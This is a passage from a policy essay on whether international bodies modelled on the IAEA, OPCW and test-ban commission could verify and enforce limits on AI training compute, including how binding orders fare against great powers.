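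A state's duty to admit IAEA inspectors comes from a safeguards agreement, not from membership of the agency. In the agreement, the state promises not to divert nuclear material to weapons and accepts declarations, measurements and inspections to verify this. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires a comprehensive agreement from every member except the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises, which are also the permanent members of the Security Council. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and let the IAEA inspect only particular facilities.

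The IAEA's safeguards system took a long time to build. The first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and Belfield points out that the agency had no model text for comprehensive inspections until the early 1970s, about thirteen years after its founding.

### From declaration to referral

A state with a safeguards agreement first declares its nuclear facilities and gives the IAEA their designs. For each facility it then submits an itemised list of the material there, with the type, quantity, form and location. Inspectors visit to count, weigh and sample, and leave cameras and seals behind. The IAEA compares the results with the state's accounts in a simple balance:

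material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A large enough gap suggests that someone has diverted material, although measurement error alone produces small gaps at plants that handle powders and liquids. Chips would be easier to account for, because each is a separate object that can carry a serial number. If a data centre starts the year with 100,000 H100s, receives 20,000 and retires 5,000, inspectors should find 115,000. If they find 113,500, the missing 1,500 could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 19 days at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier. But even a perfect count doesn't show what the chips computed, and the declared opening stock may be wrong. China's, for example, would be accurate only if it included smuggled chips.

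The IAEA also looks for things a state has left out of its reports. Since 1997 it has offered states an additional protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples that can reveal undeclared work. About once a year the agency evaluates each state's nuclear programme as a whole. Krawec (2026) explains in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that analysts compare what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and what comes from open sources or other governments.

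Krawec examined 24 of the IAEA's tools and asked whether each could work for AI. Krawec judged that a confidential hardware inventory for every data centre would be hard to introduce because it requires an authority that can compel companies to report, and rated a database of public information much higher. The IAEA's version gathers news, scientific papers, trade announcements and social media posts twice a day, and its analysts each spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the entries for their countries. Researchers could build an equivalent for AI without any government's consent, so even a host body with almost no powers could maintain one.

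If the evidence points to a breach, the inspectors report to the IAEA's director general, who informs the board. The board calls on the state to correct the breach, refers it to the Security Council and informs the General Assembly. The board can also withdraw the IAEA's technical assistance and suspend the state's membership rights, but it cannot impose sanctions or force its way into a building. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) concludes that enforcement therefore often depends on what individual governments want, especially the great powers.

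### Voluntary offers and the Taiwan arrangement

The five recognised nuclear-weapon states accept inspection only through voluntary offers, which came into force between 1978 and 1989. Each state lists some of its civilian facilities, leaving out its weapons sites, and the IAEA chooses a few to inspect. The state can later remove a facility from the list. The United States and Britain first made such offers partly to reassure West Germany and Japan, which feared that inspections would burden their nuclear industries but not American and British firms. The offers did reassure them, but were never meant to show whether a nuclear-weapon state was making bombs.

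In Taiwan, the IAEA works under a 1971 agreement with the Taiwanese authorities and the United States. It treats its dealings with Taipei as non-governmental and reports the results under the name "Taiwan, China". Beijing joined the IAEA in 1984 and has tolerated the arrangement. Much of the pressure on Taiwan to comply came from Washington, which had supplied Taiwan's reactors and fuel. In 1988, after a Taiwanese scientist defected with evidence of a secret weapons programme, the United States made Taiwan shut down the reactor at the centre of it.

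A similar agreement could admit inspectors to TSMC's packaging plants without anyone recognising Taiwan as a state. China has an obvious interest in the nuclear inspections because they help keep Taiwan from building a bomb. It might also welcome an official count of the chips leaving for American data centres, so the United States could be more reluctant than China to agree.

### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

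Iraq had a safeguards agreement in the 1980s and passed its inspections while running a large secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly. The programme was discovered only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to disarm and gave inspectors far more access than any safeguards agreement allowed. The inspectors found the uranium enrichment equipment that summer, the IAEA's board declared a breach in July, and over the next few years the inspectors dismantled the programme. They left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and returned in November 2002. In March 2003 the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear work. The United States and its allies invaded that month anyway, and their own search later confirmed the IAEA's finding.

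Because it had failed to detect the original programme, the IAEA introduced the additional protocol and began to accept intelligence from member states. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes the precautions that made governments willing to share it. The IAEA had staff sign non-disclosure agreements, restricted access to the intelligence to a few people, punished leaks, and let governments brief the director general in private. It also kept its own ability to check what governments told it.

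North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and within months IAEA inspectors' samples suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused a special inspection and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council in April 1993, but the Council only called on North Korea to comply. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme but collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors and left the treaty. The board referred the case again in February 2003, and the Council took no action. The Council first imposed broad sanctions in October 2006, days after North Korea tested a nuclear bomb. The IAEA has had no inspectors in the country since 2009.

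Iran's case shows how much the outcome of a referral depends on the Security Council's five permanent members. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Council in 2006 for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared nuclear work. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain activities and, when it refused, imposed several rounds of sanctions. A 2015 agreement suspended the sanctions in return for limits and closer inspection, but the United States withdrew in 2018, and the sanctions returned in 2025.

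On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach of its obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined later that month. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA and has since kept inspectors out of the bombed facilities, though it has let them visit undamaged sites such as the Bushehr power reactor. Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access to nuclear sites* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the board demanded access and an account of Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium but did not refer Iran to the Security Council.

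The IAEA referred Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with eight abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia, China and Niger voted against. Russia and China also joined Iran in a statement that the decision "lacks a legal basis". The Arms Control Association thinks the Council is unlikely to act, because both countries can veto sanctions. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said later that month that Iran would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. On 19 November, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran for the interruption of monitoring confused the victim with the aggressor, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV.

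Iran's complaint matters for AI as well. A state that expects an attack has reason to hide its most valuable sites, and an attacker who obtained an inspectorate's records would learn where they are. Governments might fear the same for their largest data centres, which are few and hard to move.

### Challenge inspections and the Syrian investigations

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), founded in The Hague in 1997, is closer to what an AI regime would need in that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives all its members the same duties. The United States and Russia had to declare their stockpiles and destroy them under inspection, and the United States finished in July 2023. The OPCW also routinely inspects chemical companies in the great powers.

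The convention allows unusually strong challenge inspections. Any member can demand one anywhere in another member's territory, and inspectors have to give only 12 hours' notice before they arrive in the country. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the convention. The state may protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment or logging off computers. This concession would need rewriting for a data centre, because the inspectors would be there to examine the computers.

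No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A state that did so would have to reveal some of what it knows, might find nothing, and could expect a similar request in return. The United States also weakened the procedure in 1998 with a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. An AI treaty could contain a similar right to inspect any data centre, and its members might be just as unwilling to use it.

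The OPCW's hardest case has been Syria, which joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Under a plan that the United States and Russia had negotiated and the Security Council endorsed, Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals within a year. Attacks continued, and a joint UN–OPCW team blamed the Syrian government for several of them. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in 2017. OPCW members then voted in 2018 to let the organisation name perpetrators itself. In its first report, in 2020, the OPCW's new team held the Syrian air force responsible for three attacks.

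In 2021 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons suspended Syria's voting rights, but Russia's support for Syria kept the Security Council from going further, as Wasil recounts. Russia could not, however, stop the investigation once it no longer depended on the Council. An AI agency would benefit from the same power to investigate and publish on its own authority.

That power has been less effective against a permanent member of the Security Council. The United States determined in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. That November, Wasil noted that the OPCW had not opened an official investigation into the alleged violations.

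### A monitoring network without a treaty in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has been open for signature since 1996 but will take effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. The United States and China have signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. A preparatory commission in Vienna nevertheless runs most of the planned network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories. The network monitors for explosions underground, underwater and in the air, and tests the air for radioactive particles. It detected all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The commission cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty is in force.

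States could use the same legal device for AI, with a preparatory commission that collects incident reports or keeps a voluntary chip register while they argue about limits. They would get less from it, because a training run produces no signal comparable to the seismic waves from an underground explosion, which other countries can detect whether or not the testing state cooperates. Satellites can spot a large data centre and its power supply, but monitors need help from someone inside to learn what it is computing.

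### Inspecting data centres or certifying regulators

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency with three tasks taken from the IAEA: setting safety standards, monitoring compliance, and promoting research and sharing the benefits of AI. It would grow in five phases. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would first evaluate new models and then learn to pool data and methods. International AI summits would turn their practices into common standards. The agency would check compliance remotely, and would try out audits and inspections of data centres only in the last phase.

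For the remote checks, an auditor would send a cryptographic challenge to a randomly chosen chip. If no answer comes back in time, the chip may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. Inspectors would visit only the largest clusters, where they would check randomly selected racks for tampering. Belfield expects such an agency to deal with between five and ten companies.

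Trager and colleagues instead propose an International AI Organization that would inspect governments. They model it on the UN agencies for aviation and shipping and on the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' defences against money laundering. The organisation would certify a country if its laws met the international standard and its regulator could enforce them. The regulator would license three things: models trained with more than, say, 10^24 FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A data centre with a thousand H100s would reach the training threshold in about 29 days. Small states without a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

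Certified states would refuse to sell chips to uncertified states or to import products made with those states' AI. Aviation works partly this way. The UN's aviation agency audits each country's safety system, and the US Federal Aviation Administration can ban the airlines of countries that fall short. Trager and colleagues would also require states to impose these trade restrictions in order to be certified. Members would then punish violators by default, and governments would have to act together to avoid doing so. Trager and colleagues recognise that, in this version, the departure of one large market might set off a series of others.

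| Body | What it inspects | Access it needs | Who acts on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Nuclear material and facilities, mostly in states without nuclear weapons | Accounts, site visits, samples, cameras | The Security Council and individual states |
| OPCW | Chemical stockpiles and industry in all member states | Declarations, site visits, samples | Its members, by suspending rights; the Security Council |
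| Test ban commission | Signals from explosions worldwide | Monitoring stations, many of them on members' territory | Individual states and the Security Council |
| International AI Agency (Belfield) | Companies and their largest data centres | Remote chip checks, later visits to selected racks | National regulators and chip-exporting states |
| International AI Organization (Trager and colleagues) | National laws and regulators | Government records and evidence of enforcement | Certified states, through their trade laws |

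The certification design would be easier to negotiate because foreign inspectors would not need to enter American or Chinese laboratories. But everyone else would have to trust American regulators to judge American companies and Chinese regulators to judge Chinese ones. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, once compared nuclear inspections to lift inspections and said that a notice from the building's owner might be less credible than one from an outside inspector. Certification also covers only civilian AI, so a government could avoid it by moving a training run into a military programme.

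The penalties would work best on states that depend on foreign chips and customers. Europe could, at little cost, stop importing products made with uncertified Malaysian AI, but a ban on everything made with American AI would disrupt much of Europe's economy.

Belfield's agency would produce more direct evidence, but it needs the access that frontier states are least likely to give. Belfield expects it to begin as a group of US allies without China, because of the chip controls, general hostility and fears of espionage. Those allies would enforce the agency's standards through a separate Secure Chips Agreement, withholding chips from states that break them.

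Two other proposals are meant to shorten the time between a finding and a response. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes giving an international network of safety institutes the authority to pause development when an audit finds unacceptable risks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes building limits into the chips, for example by requiring a licence that runs out after a certain amount of computing. These limits can stop work faster than the Security Council can meet. But under either proposal, the state whose developers would have to stop must first agree to obey the institutes or install the chips.

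### How far the nuclear analogy holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of those that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits. Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where the two technologies differ, because it also shows which nuclear arrangements would fail for AI.

Belfield argues that only the finished AI model is intangible, since training one takes expensive machines and a great deal of electricity. By 2030 the largest run could need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and five gigawatts. Belfield makes this argument in reply to the most common complaint about the nuclear comparison, that AI is software, which anyone can copy, while uranium is heavy, rare and radioactive. Many steps in chip production also depend on just one to three companies, whereas between six and 59 manufacturers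 make each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control.

Inspection is a good way to govern training, but not what happens after a model's release. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten training examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, undid a model's safety training, which no compute threshold could catch. A stolen model can also run on any suitable hardware without being retrained, whereas each new bomb requires more enriched uranium. Inspectors could therefore help to control who trains the most capable models, but the trained parameters would need strict security rules as well.

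Speed is a more serious difficulty. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, because a state could turn the material into bomb parts in days or weeks. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage suggests that some dangerous changes in AI might take only hours, minutes or seconds, though others could take months. Brundage hopes that trustworthy AI auditors could keep up. They could read logs faster than human inspectors, but a board of diplomats would still have to decide what the findings meant.

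Critics also say that governments don't agree on the danger of AI the way they agreed on the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Belfield answered in 2024 that the main states already agreed to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that tests of new models would provide more evidence. At the Security Council meeting of September 2026, most speakers accepted that the risks were serious, which partly supports Belfield, but the permanent members still disagreed about who should deal with them.

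Governments also agreed less about nuclear control than critics imply. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to own all dangerous nuclear activity, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as a way to preserve American dominance. The IAEA, founded in 1957, had far weaker powers and attracted governments partly by promising help with nuclear energy. Governments can evidently create an inspectorate before they agree on everything, if it also offers them other benefits.

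The objection that inspections could leak secrets is harder to answer. An inspector who studies a training run closely enough to judge its safety may learn how to repeat it. Trager and colleagues note that states are believed to have used the IAEA to acquire nuclear technology. Even a safety standard can reveal secrets. If one company finds a method that cuts the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of ten, the threshold should fall, but explaining the change could alert every competitor.

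Some oversight is possible without disclosing sensitive details. Remote checks reveal little about the computation, and a regulator can estimate efficiency from a model's test scores and total compute without seeing the method. A state could also recommend a new standard without giving its technical reasons, much as governments share intelligence with the IAEA without naming sources. Trager and colleagues still expect frontier states to withhold some information that would benefit the public if shared. The agency would therefore be able to count chips and confirm declared runs well before it could judge whether a model was safe.

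### Inspecting the strongest states

These replies make an AI inspectorate look technically plausible, but they do not provide the political bargain that nuclear inspection depends on. The five permanent members of the Security Council all wanted to prevent other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, so they shared an interest in inspections that fell mostly on others. Trager and colleagues doubt that AI offers the same shared interest, because some of the five would see inspections as a chance to study their rivals' best companies. They therefore leave open whether the organisation they propose should belong to the UN.

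If an AI agency copied the nuclear arrangement, it would spend most of its effort in countries with little advanced computing. *Who Watches the Watchers*, a study of 128 arms-control agreements, warns of this outcome and finds that as monitoring gets stronger, the burden on inspected states grows, while their power to challenge the results lags behind. Such an agency would be unfair to poorer countries and would miss the main risk, since most of the hardware is in the United States and China.

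The chemical convention shows that great powers will sometimes accept the same inspections as everyone else. But by the 1990s the United States and Russia had little military use for their chemical weapons and were already planning to destroy them. In 2026 the United States and China both regard advanced AI as a source of economic and military strength. Under a system of voluntary offers, each would choose which of its data centres to list, and could leave out those it most wanted to keep private, which inspectors would most need to see.

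## Whether a binding order can hold a state that can resist it

A binding order on what inspectors may see or what developers may train can still fail against a great power if nobody can punish disobedience. Although the order's legal validity depends on who adopted it and by what procedure, whether a state obeys depends largely on what it expects to lose by refusing. Enforcement is hardest against the United States and China, because each can veto a penalty and other countries could not cut off either economy without hurting themselves.

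### When obeying is the better choice

Suppose a government cares only about gains and losses. It will obey a rule if

B < d × (q × C + R)

where

- B is what the state gains by breaking the rule,
- d is the chance that others detect the breach,
- q is the chance that a penalty follows detection,
- C is what the penalty costs the state, and
- R is what the state loses when its rivals drop their own restraint in response.

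A state that nobody catches loses nothing, so d multiplies both kinds of loss. Even a severe penalty has no effect if q is zero, because somebody has to impose it. R requires no vote or ruling, because a rival that learns of the breach can resume unrestrained training the same day.

The numbers in the table are purely illustrative. In every row, breaking a cap on training is worth 100 to the state.

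| State | d | q | C | R | Expected cost of a breach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak state with no protector | 0.8 | 0.7 | 300 | 0 | 168 | Obeys |
| Veto holder with no serious rival | 0.8 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 0 | Breaks the cap |
| Either of two rivals, good monitoring | 0.8 | 0 | 300 | 150 | 120 | Obeys |
| Either of two rivals, weaker monitoring | 0.6 | 0 | 300 | 150 | 90 | Breaks the cap |

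A penalty ten times as severe would not change the veto holder's decision. The two rivals obey even with no prospect of a penalty, because each would rather live with the cap than face an unrestrained competitor, but only if the chance of detection is above 100/150, or about 67%.

Reaching that level could be difficult. The 10^27 FLOP run imagined earlier would take a million H100s about 29 days. If inspectors visit a data centre once every 60 days, on a day the operator can't predict, they have slightly less than an even chance of arriving during the run. For a two-thirds chance, they would have to visit at least every six weeks. Power records might reveal the run later, but only after the state had finished training its model.

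Late detection may leave rivals with no useful response. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) point out in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that reciprocity works only if the cheated side can still retaliate, and that one breach with a powerful enough AI system might make retaliation impossible. R would then be close to zero just when B was largest. A regime's designers would therefore need to compare how long it takes to discover a violation with how long the violator needs to gain a decisive advantage. They would also need to know whether other states could disrupt the programme between discovery and that point, by conventional force if necessary.

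R can operate under a UN treaty as well as under an agreement between two powers. If the United States and China both ratified a UN cap, each would still have reason to fear that the other would return to racing. The host body matters mainly because it affects d and q, by influencing which inspectors get in, whether other governments believe their findings, and who can block a penalty. A UN inspectorate might persuade more countries that a breach had happened, while a two-power agreement might get more of the intelligence that Washington and Beijing collect on each other.

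R also depends on how close the rivals are. If the United States reached the seventeenfold lead in Rhodium Group's most lopsided scenario, a Chinese return to unrestrained training would harm the United States fairly little, so that prospect would do little to keep Washington to a cap. Export controls give the United States more leverage over China, but they also weaken the main pressure on the United States to keep its own promises.

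### Orders that nobody could enforce

Nicaragua obtained the best-known judgment against a great power. In 1984 it sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, the UN's court in The Hague, for supporting the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government, and for mining Nicaraguan waters. The court's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* summarises what followed. In May 1984 the court ordered the United States to stop obstructing Nicaragua's ports. The United States disputed the court's jurisdiction, lost on that point in November, and withdrew from the proceedings in January 1985. In June 1986 the court decided that the United States had unlawfully used force and intervened in Nicaragua, and that it had to stop and pay reparation. The judges voted twelve to three on the finding about the contras.

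Article 94 of the UN Charter requires states to comply with the court's judgments in their own cases, and lets the winner turn to the Security Council if the loser does not comply. Nicaragua did so, and on 31 July 1986 the United States vetoed a draft resolution supporting the judgment. In October President Reagan signed a law that, according to the Soviet delegate in the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Seven Hundred and Seventeenth Meeting* (1986), gave the contras $100 million. A second draft called for full and immediate compliance. The American delegate replied that nothing in the Charter could create consent to jurisdiction where none existed. On 28 October eleven members voted for the draft, three abstained and the United States vetoed it, according to a United Nations table. The General Assembly called for compliance a few days later by 94 votes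 to 3, but could not enforce it.

Congress ended military aid to the contras in 1988, but the judgment explains little of that decision, because the Iran-Contra scandal and a regional peace plan had already weakened support for the war in Washington. Nicaragua elected a new government in 1990 and dropped the case the next year. *Discontinuance by Nicaragua of Case Against the United States* notes that the government cited agreements with Washington on economic, commercial and technical development. The court never decided how much the United States owed. Enforcement failed even though Nicaragua had proved the breach in public, because Nicaragua had no way around the US veto and nothing comparable to threaten in return.

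The Philippines won a similar victory over China in July 2016. A tribunal set up under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which both countries had ratified, found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights over resources in most of the South China Sea. It also found that China had violated Philippine rights by interfering with fishing and oil exploration and by building artificial islands. China, which had refused to take part, called the award null and void and kept the islands. The convention makes such awards binding but gives no one the job of enforcing them. China let Filipino fishermen return to the disputed Scarborough Shoal in October 2016, but only after President Duterte had set the award aside and gone to Beijing to improve relations.

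Russia, by contrast, suffered severe penalties and still disobeyed. On 16 March 2022, three weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the International Court of Justice ordered Russia by 13 votes to 2 to suspend its military operations. Russia rejected the order and continued the war. Its veto protected it from the Security Council but not from other governments, which had already frozen some $300 billion of its central bank's reserves and cut back trade. These governments were responding to the invasion rather than to the court. Moscow evidently valued its aims in Ukraine more than what it lost through sanctions. A government that expected advanced AI to decide its security might make the same calculation about a training cap, so removing the veto would not guarantee obedience.

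### Trade rulings and the threat of retaliation

Great powers have obeyed some rulings against them, especially in trade. In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30% on steel imports. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, upheld a ruling against the tariffs in November 2003. The European Union was ready to put duties on about $2.2 billion of American exports, some chosen for their political effect, such as citrus fruit from Florida, a state Bush needed to win in 2004. Bush lifted the tariffs on 4 December, days before the European duties were due to start. American manufacturers that used steel had also complained about its price, so the tariffs were losing their political value at home as the penalty became almost certain.

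China's decision to end its export quotas on rare earths is harder to interpret. The United States, the European Union and Japan brought a WTO case in 2012 and won in 2014, and China abolished the quotas at the start of 2015. It faced possible retaliation and had an interest in a trading system that kept foreign markets open to its exports. But rare-earth prices had fallen steeply since 2011, mines outside China had increased production, and Chinese exporters were no longer using their full quotas. China therefore gave up little by complying, and it kept its power to license exports, which it used against the United States ten years later.

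The WTO made penalties more likely by removing a veto. Under its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the losing state could block both the ruling and any authorised retaliation, and sanctions were used only once. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, explain that the WTO reversed this rule. A ruling now takes effect, and the winner may retaliate, unless every member, including the winner, agrees otherwise. The WTO left retaliation to the injured states, so it needed no police force or sanctions budget, but this made the system more useful to the European Union than to a small country with few imports to restrict.

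The United States later found another way to stop rulings. WTO members appoint the Appellate Body's judges by consensus, and from 2017 the United States blocked every new appointment, complaining that the judges had exceeded their powers. In December 2019 the body fell below the three members it needs to hear an appeal. A government that lost a case could then keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing, because no one could hear the appeal. The United States did this in January 2023 after losing a dispute over a newer set of steel tariffs. The European Union, China and others had set up a substitute appeal procedure in 2020, but it binds only those who join. A compute regime with automatic penalties would have the same weakness if one state could block the appointment of its judges or inspectors.

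Retaliation in a compute regime would also have to be large enough to matter. The steel dispute involved a few billion dollars of trade between two economies of similar size. A supplier club could threaten to withhold chips or tools, but the United States is the most important supplier.

Companies are easier to penalize than their governments. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that even countries that are behind in technology can fine a multinational such as Google billions of dollars. A government with a large market could impose similar penalties on a developer that trained a model above a compute threshold, even if Washington had approved it. This would put pressure on companies that want foreign customers but do little against a military project, and Emery-Xu and colleagues expect governments to become more directly involved as AI becomes more powerful.

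### The dispute over compliance without coercion

The explanations so far have relied mostly on penalties and retaliation. The American lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes think that this gives them too much weight. In *On Compliance* (1993), they argue that governments rarely use sanctions because sanctions are expensive, difficult to organise and of doubtful effect, and that states tend to keep their agreements anyway.

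They offer several reasons. Officials don't have time to weigh the pros and cons of every promise again, so they usually follow the rule until something important changes. A treaty also becomes part of the routine of government departments, and an official who wants to break it openly has to persuade the others. States negotiate the treaties they join, and those negotiations can change what they believe their interests to be. When states do fall short, the cause is often an unclear rule or a lack of administrative capacity, in which case clearer procedures, technical help and more openness would work better than punishment.

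Chayes and Chayes treat states' tendency to comply with treaties as a working assumption, because they think nobody could test it statistically. They ask, for example, how a researcher would weigh Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against its unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. They also argue that a treaty needs only enough compliance to protect the interests behind it, rather than perfect obedience, although security treaties usually need more than others. Similarly, most American drivers exceed the speed limit by a little, and the police tolerate it because the roads still work.

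One of their examples involves a great power, the Soviet Union, which built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia in the 1980s. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, allowed early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outwards. This one was 700 kilometres from the Mongolian border and pointed across Siberia. The United States raised the matter for years and linked it to progress on future arms agreements. Moscow first called it a space-tracking radar, but eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove it. The treaty remained in force throughout.

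No court or council ordered the Soviet Union to do this, so the case supports the view that persistent diplomacy can correct a breach. But the United States had leverage, because Moscow wanted further agreements with it. The United States could also wait safely, since one badly placed radar did not threaten its ability to retaliate. It might be less patient about a secret training run. Chayes and Chayes themselves accept that a regime could collapse after a particularly serious violation by a major player.

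Political scientists call the two sides of this dispute management and enforcement, as *Paths to Compliance* (2003) describes. Downs and his co-authors take the enforcement side. They accept that states mostly comply with treaties, but suspect this is because states mostly sign easy ones. They compare this to a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes because it has switched to simpler music. A listener unaware of the switch might wrongly conclude that rehearsals are useless.

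Downs and colleagues judge a treaty by its depth, or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to reduce them. If one cheats, the other punishes it by abandoning the agreement for a number of periods. Sustaining a 5% reduction requires the threat of two periods of punishment. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment must last longer. Even the threat of permanent punishment can't sustain a reduction of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the payoffs they assume, but the model explains why two states might be unable to keep an agreement that would benefit both. The penalty also has to match the cheater's gain rather than the harm to others, so a response proportionate to the harm may be too weak.

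Downs and colleagues argue that many US–Soviet arms control agreements required very little. The first strategic arms agreement, in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers. The second, in 1979, would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. The treaties at the end of the Cold War are a problem for their argument, because they made real cuts with no formal provision for penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union was changing so much politically that it would probably have armed less anyway. That is plausible, but it makes the treaties with the deepest cuts weak evidence for either side. Formal penalties are also only part of enforcement. Dai notes that some US–Soviet agreements held partly because the parties expected a dramatic breach to be punished, even though the texts did not mention punishment.

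Each side of the dispute is more convincing about a different kind of compute rule. A duty to declare large data centres is shallow, because companies and governments already keep most of the records. States might comply out of routine, and late or incomplete reports would probably be due to understaffed ministries, as Chayes and Chayes expect. A cap like the one Larsen and Dean propose is deep, because companies would have to give up most of their capability research. Good administration alone is unlikely to keep a state within the cap while a rival might be cheating.

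Openness may help with both kinds of rule. Chayes and Chayes argue that a high chance of discovery can deter a violator even without sanctions, because it reduces the benefit of cheating. If China learned of a secret American run in its first week, it could start one of its own, and the American lead would be worth less. In the condition above, early detection would lower B as well as raise d. Downs and colleagues think openness works mostly by provoking a reaction, so someone must still be able and willing to react.

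### A superpower that can act outside the Council

A great power can also use its strength to obtain a binding order in the first place. Voeten (2001), in *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, models bargaining between states that disagree and can each veto a decision. One of them is a superpower that could also act alone or with an ally. The option to act alone helps the superpower get agreements that other states would otherwise veto, though it usually doesn't get everything it wants.

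In an invented example, chip export policies range from 0 (no controls) to 10 (very strict controls). The United States wants 10, while another veto holder wants 0, the current policy. If the United States cannot act alone, the other state vetoes any controls. Now suppose the United States could achieve 7 alone, but with diplomatic damage it considers as bad as losing three points on the scale. Acting alone would then be as good for it as an agreed policy of 4, so it would prefer any agreement above 4. The other state would prefer any agreement below 7, because its veto would lead to 7. The two can therefore agree on a policy between 4 and 7.

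The bargaining can fail if others doubt that the superpower will act. Voeten finds that under some conditions this uncertainty can lead to unilateral action that everyone would have preferred to avoid. The political science site Good Authority's *All this has happened before … and it will happen again* (2013) applied the model to the US–Russian plan for Syria's chemical weapons, which the two governments agreed to while the United States was threatening air strikes.

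Export controls already let the United States act alone on compute. It might therefore persuade China and Russia to accept Council rules on chip smuggling or cloud customers in third countries, if those rules were milder than what it would otherwise impose. But under this model, the same leverage would not help restrain the United States, which would accept only an order it liked at least as much as acting alone and would probably reject a tight cap on American training.

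Thompson's *Coercion Through IOs* gives another reason for powerful states to go through the Council. Because the Council's members have varied interests, foreign governments and publics can infer something from its approval about the aims of the state applying pressure, and this affects how much support that state gets. A chip embargo that Russia and China had voted for would look less like an American attempt to keep a commercial lead. More countries would probably join it, raising both q and C for the target. The UN could add a good deal to great-power leverage against other states, even though it adds almost nothing against the great powers themselves.

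### Giving up a weapon that has no substitute

The two rivals in the table obey the cap because R is larger than B when monitoring is good. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that great powers will ever judge R to be larger than B for a truly important weapon. They find no clear case in which major powers accepted verifiable limits on developing a powerful military technology without a substitute for it.

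Three treaties seem to contradict this. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and stockpiling of germ weapons. But these weapons could harm the side that used them, and nuclear weapons were a better deterrent. British analysts thought that germ weapons added almost nothing to the deterrent effect of the megaton bomb. The convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it on a large scale. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit after the superpowers had largely lost interest in putting them there, and it limited deployment but not development. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted missile defences that did not work very well. The United States withdrew in 2002, when such defences had begun to look more useful.

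Emery-Xu and colleagues list many other arms treaties without discussing each one, and some are better tests. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 made the United States and the Soviet Union destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, under close inspection. It shows that great powers will accept intrusive monitoring of important weapons. But both countries kept substitutes, including missiles on submarines and aircraft and longer-range missiles that could hit the same targets. The United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

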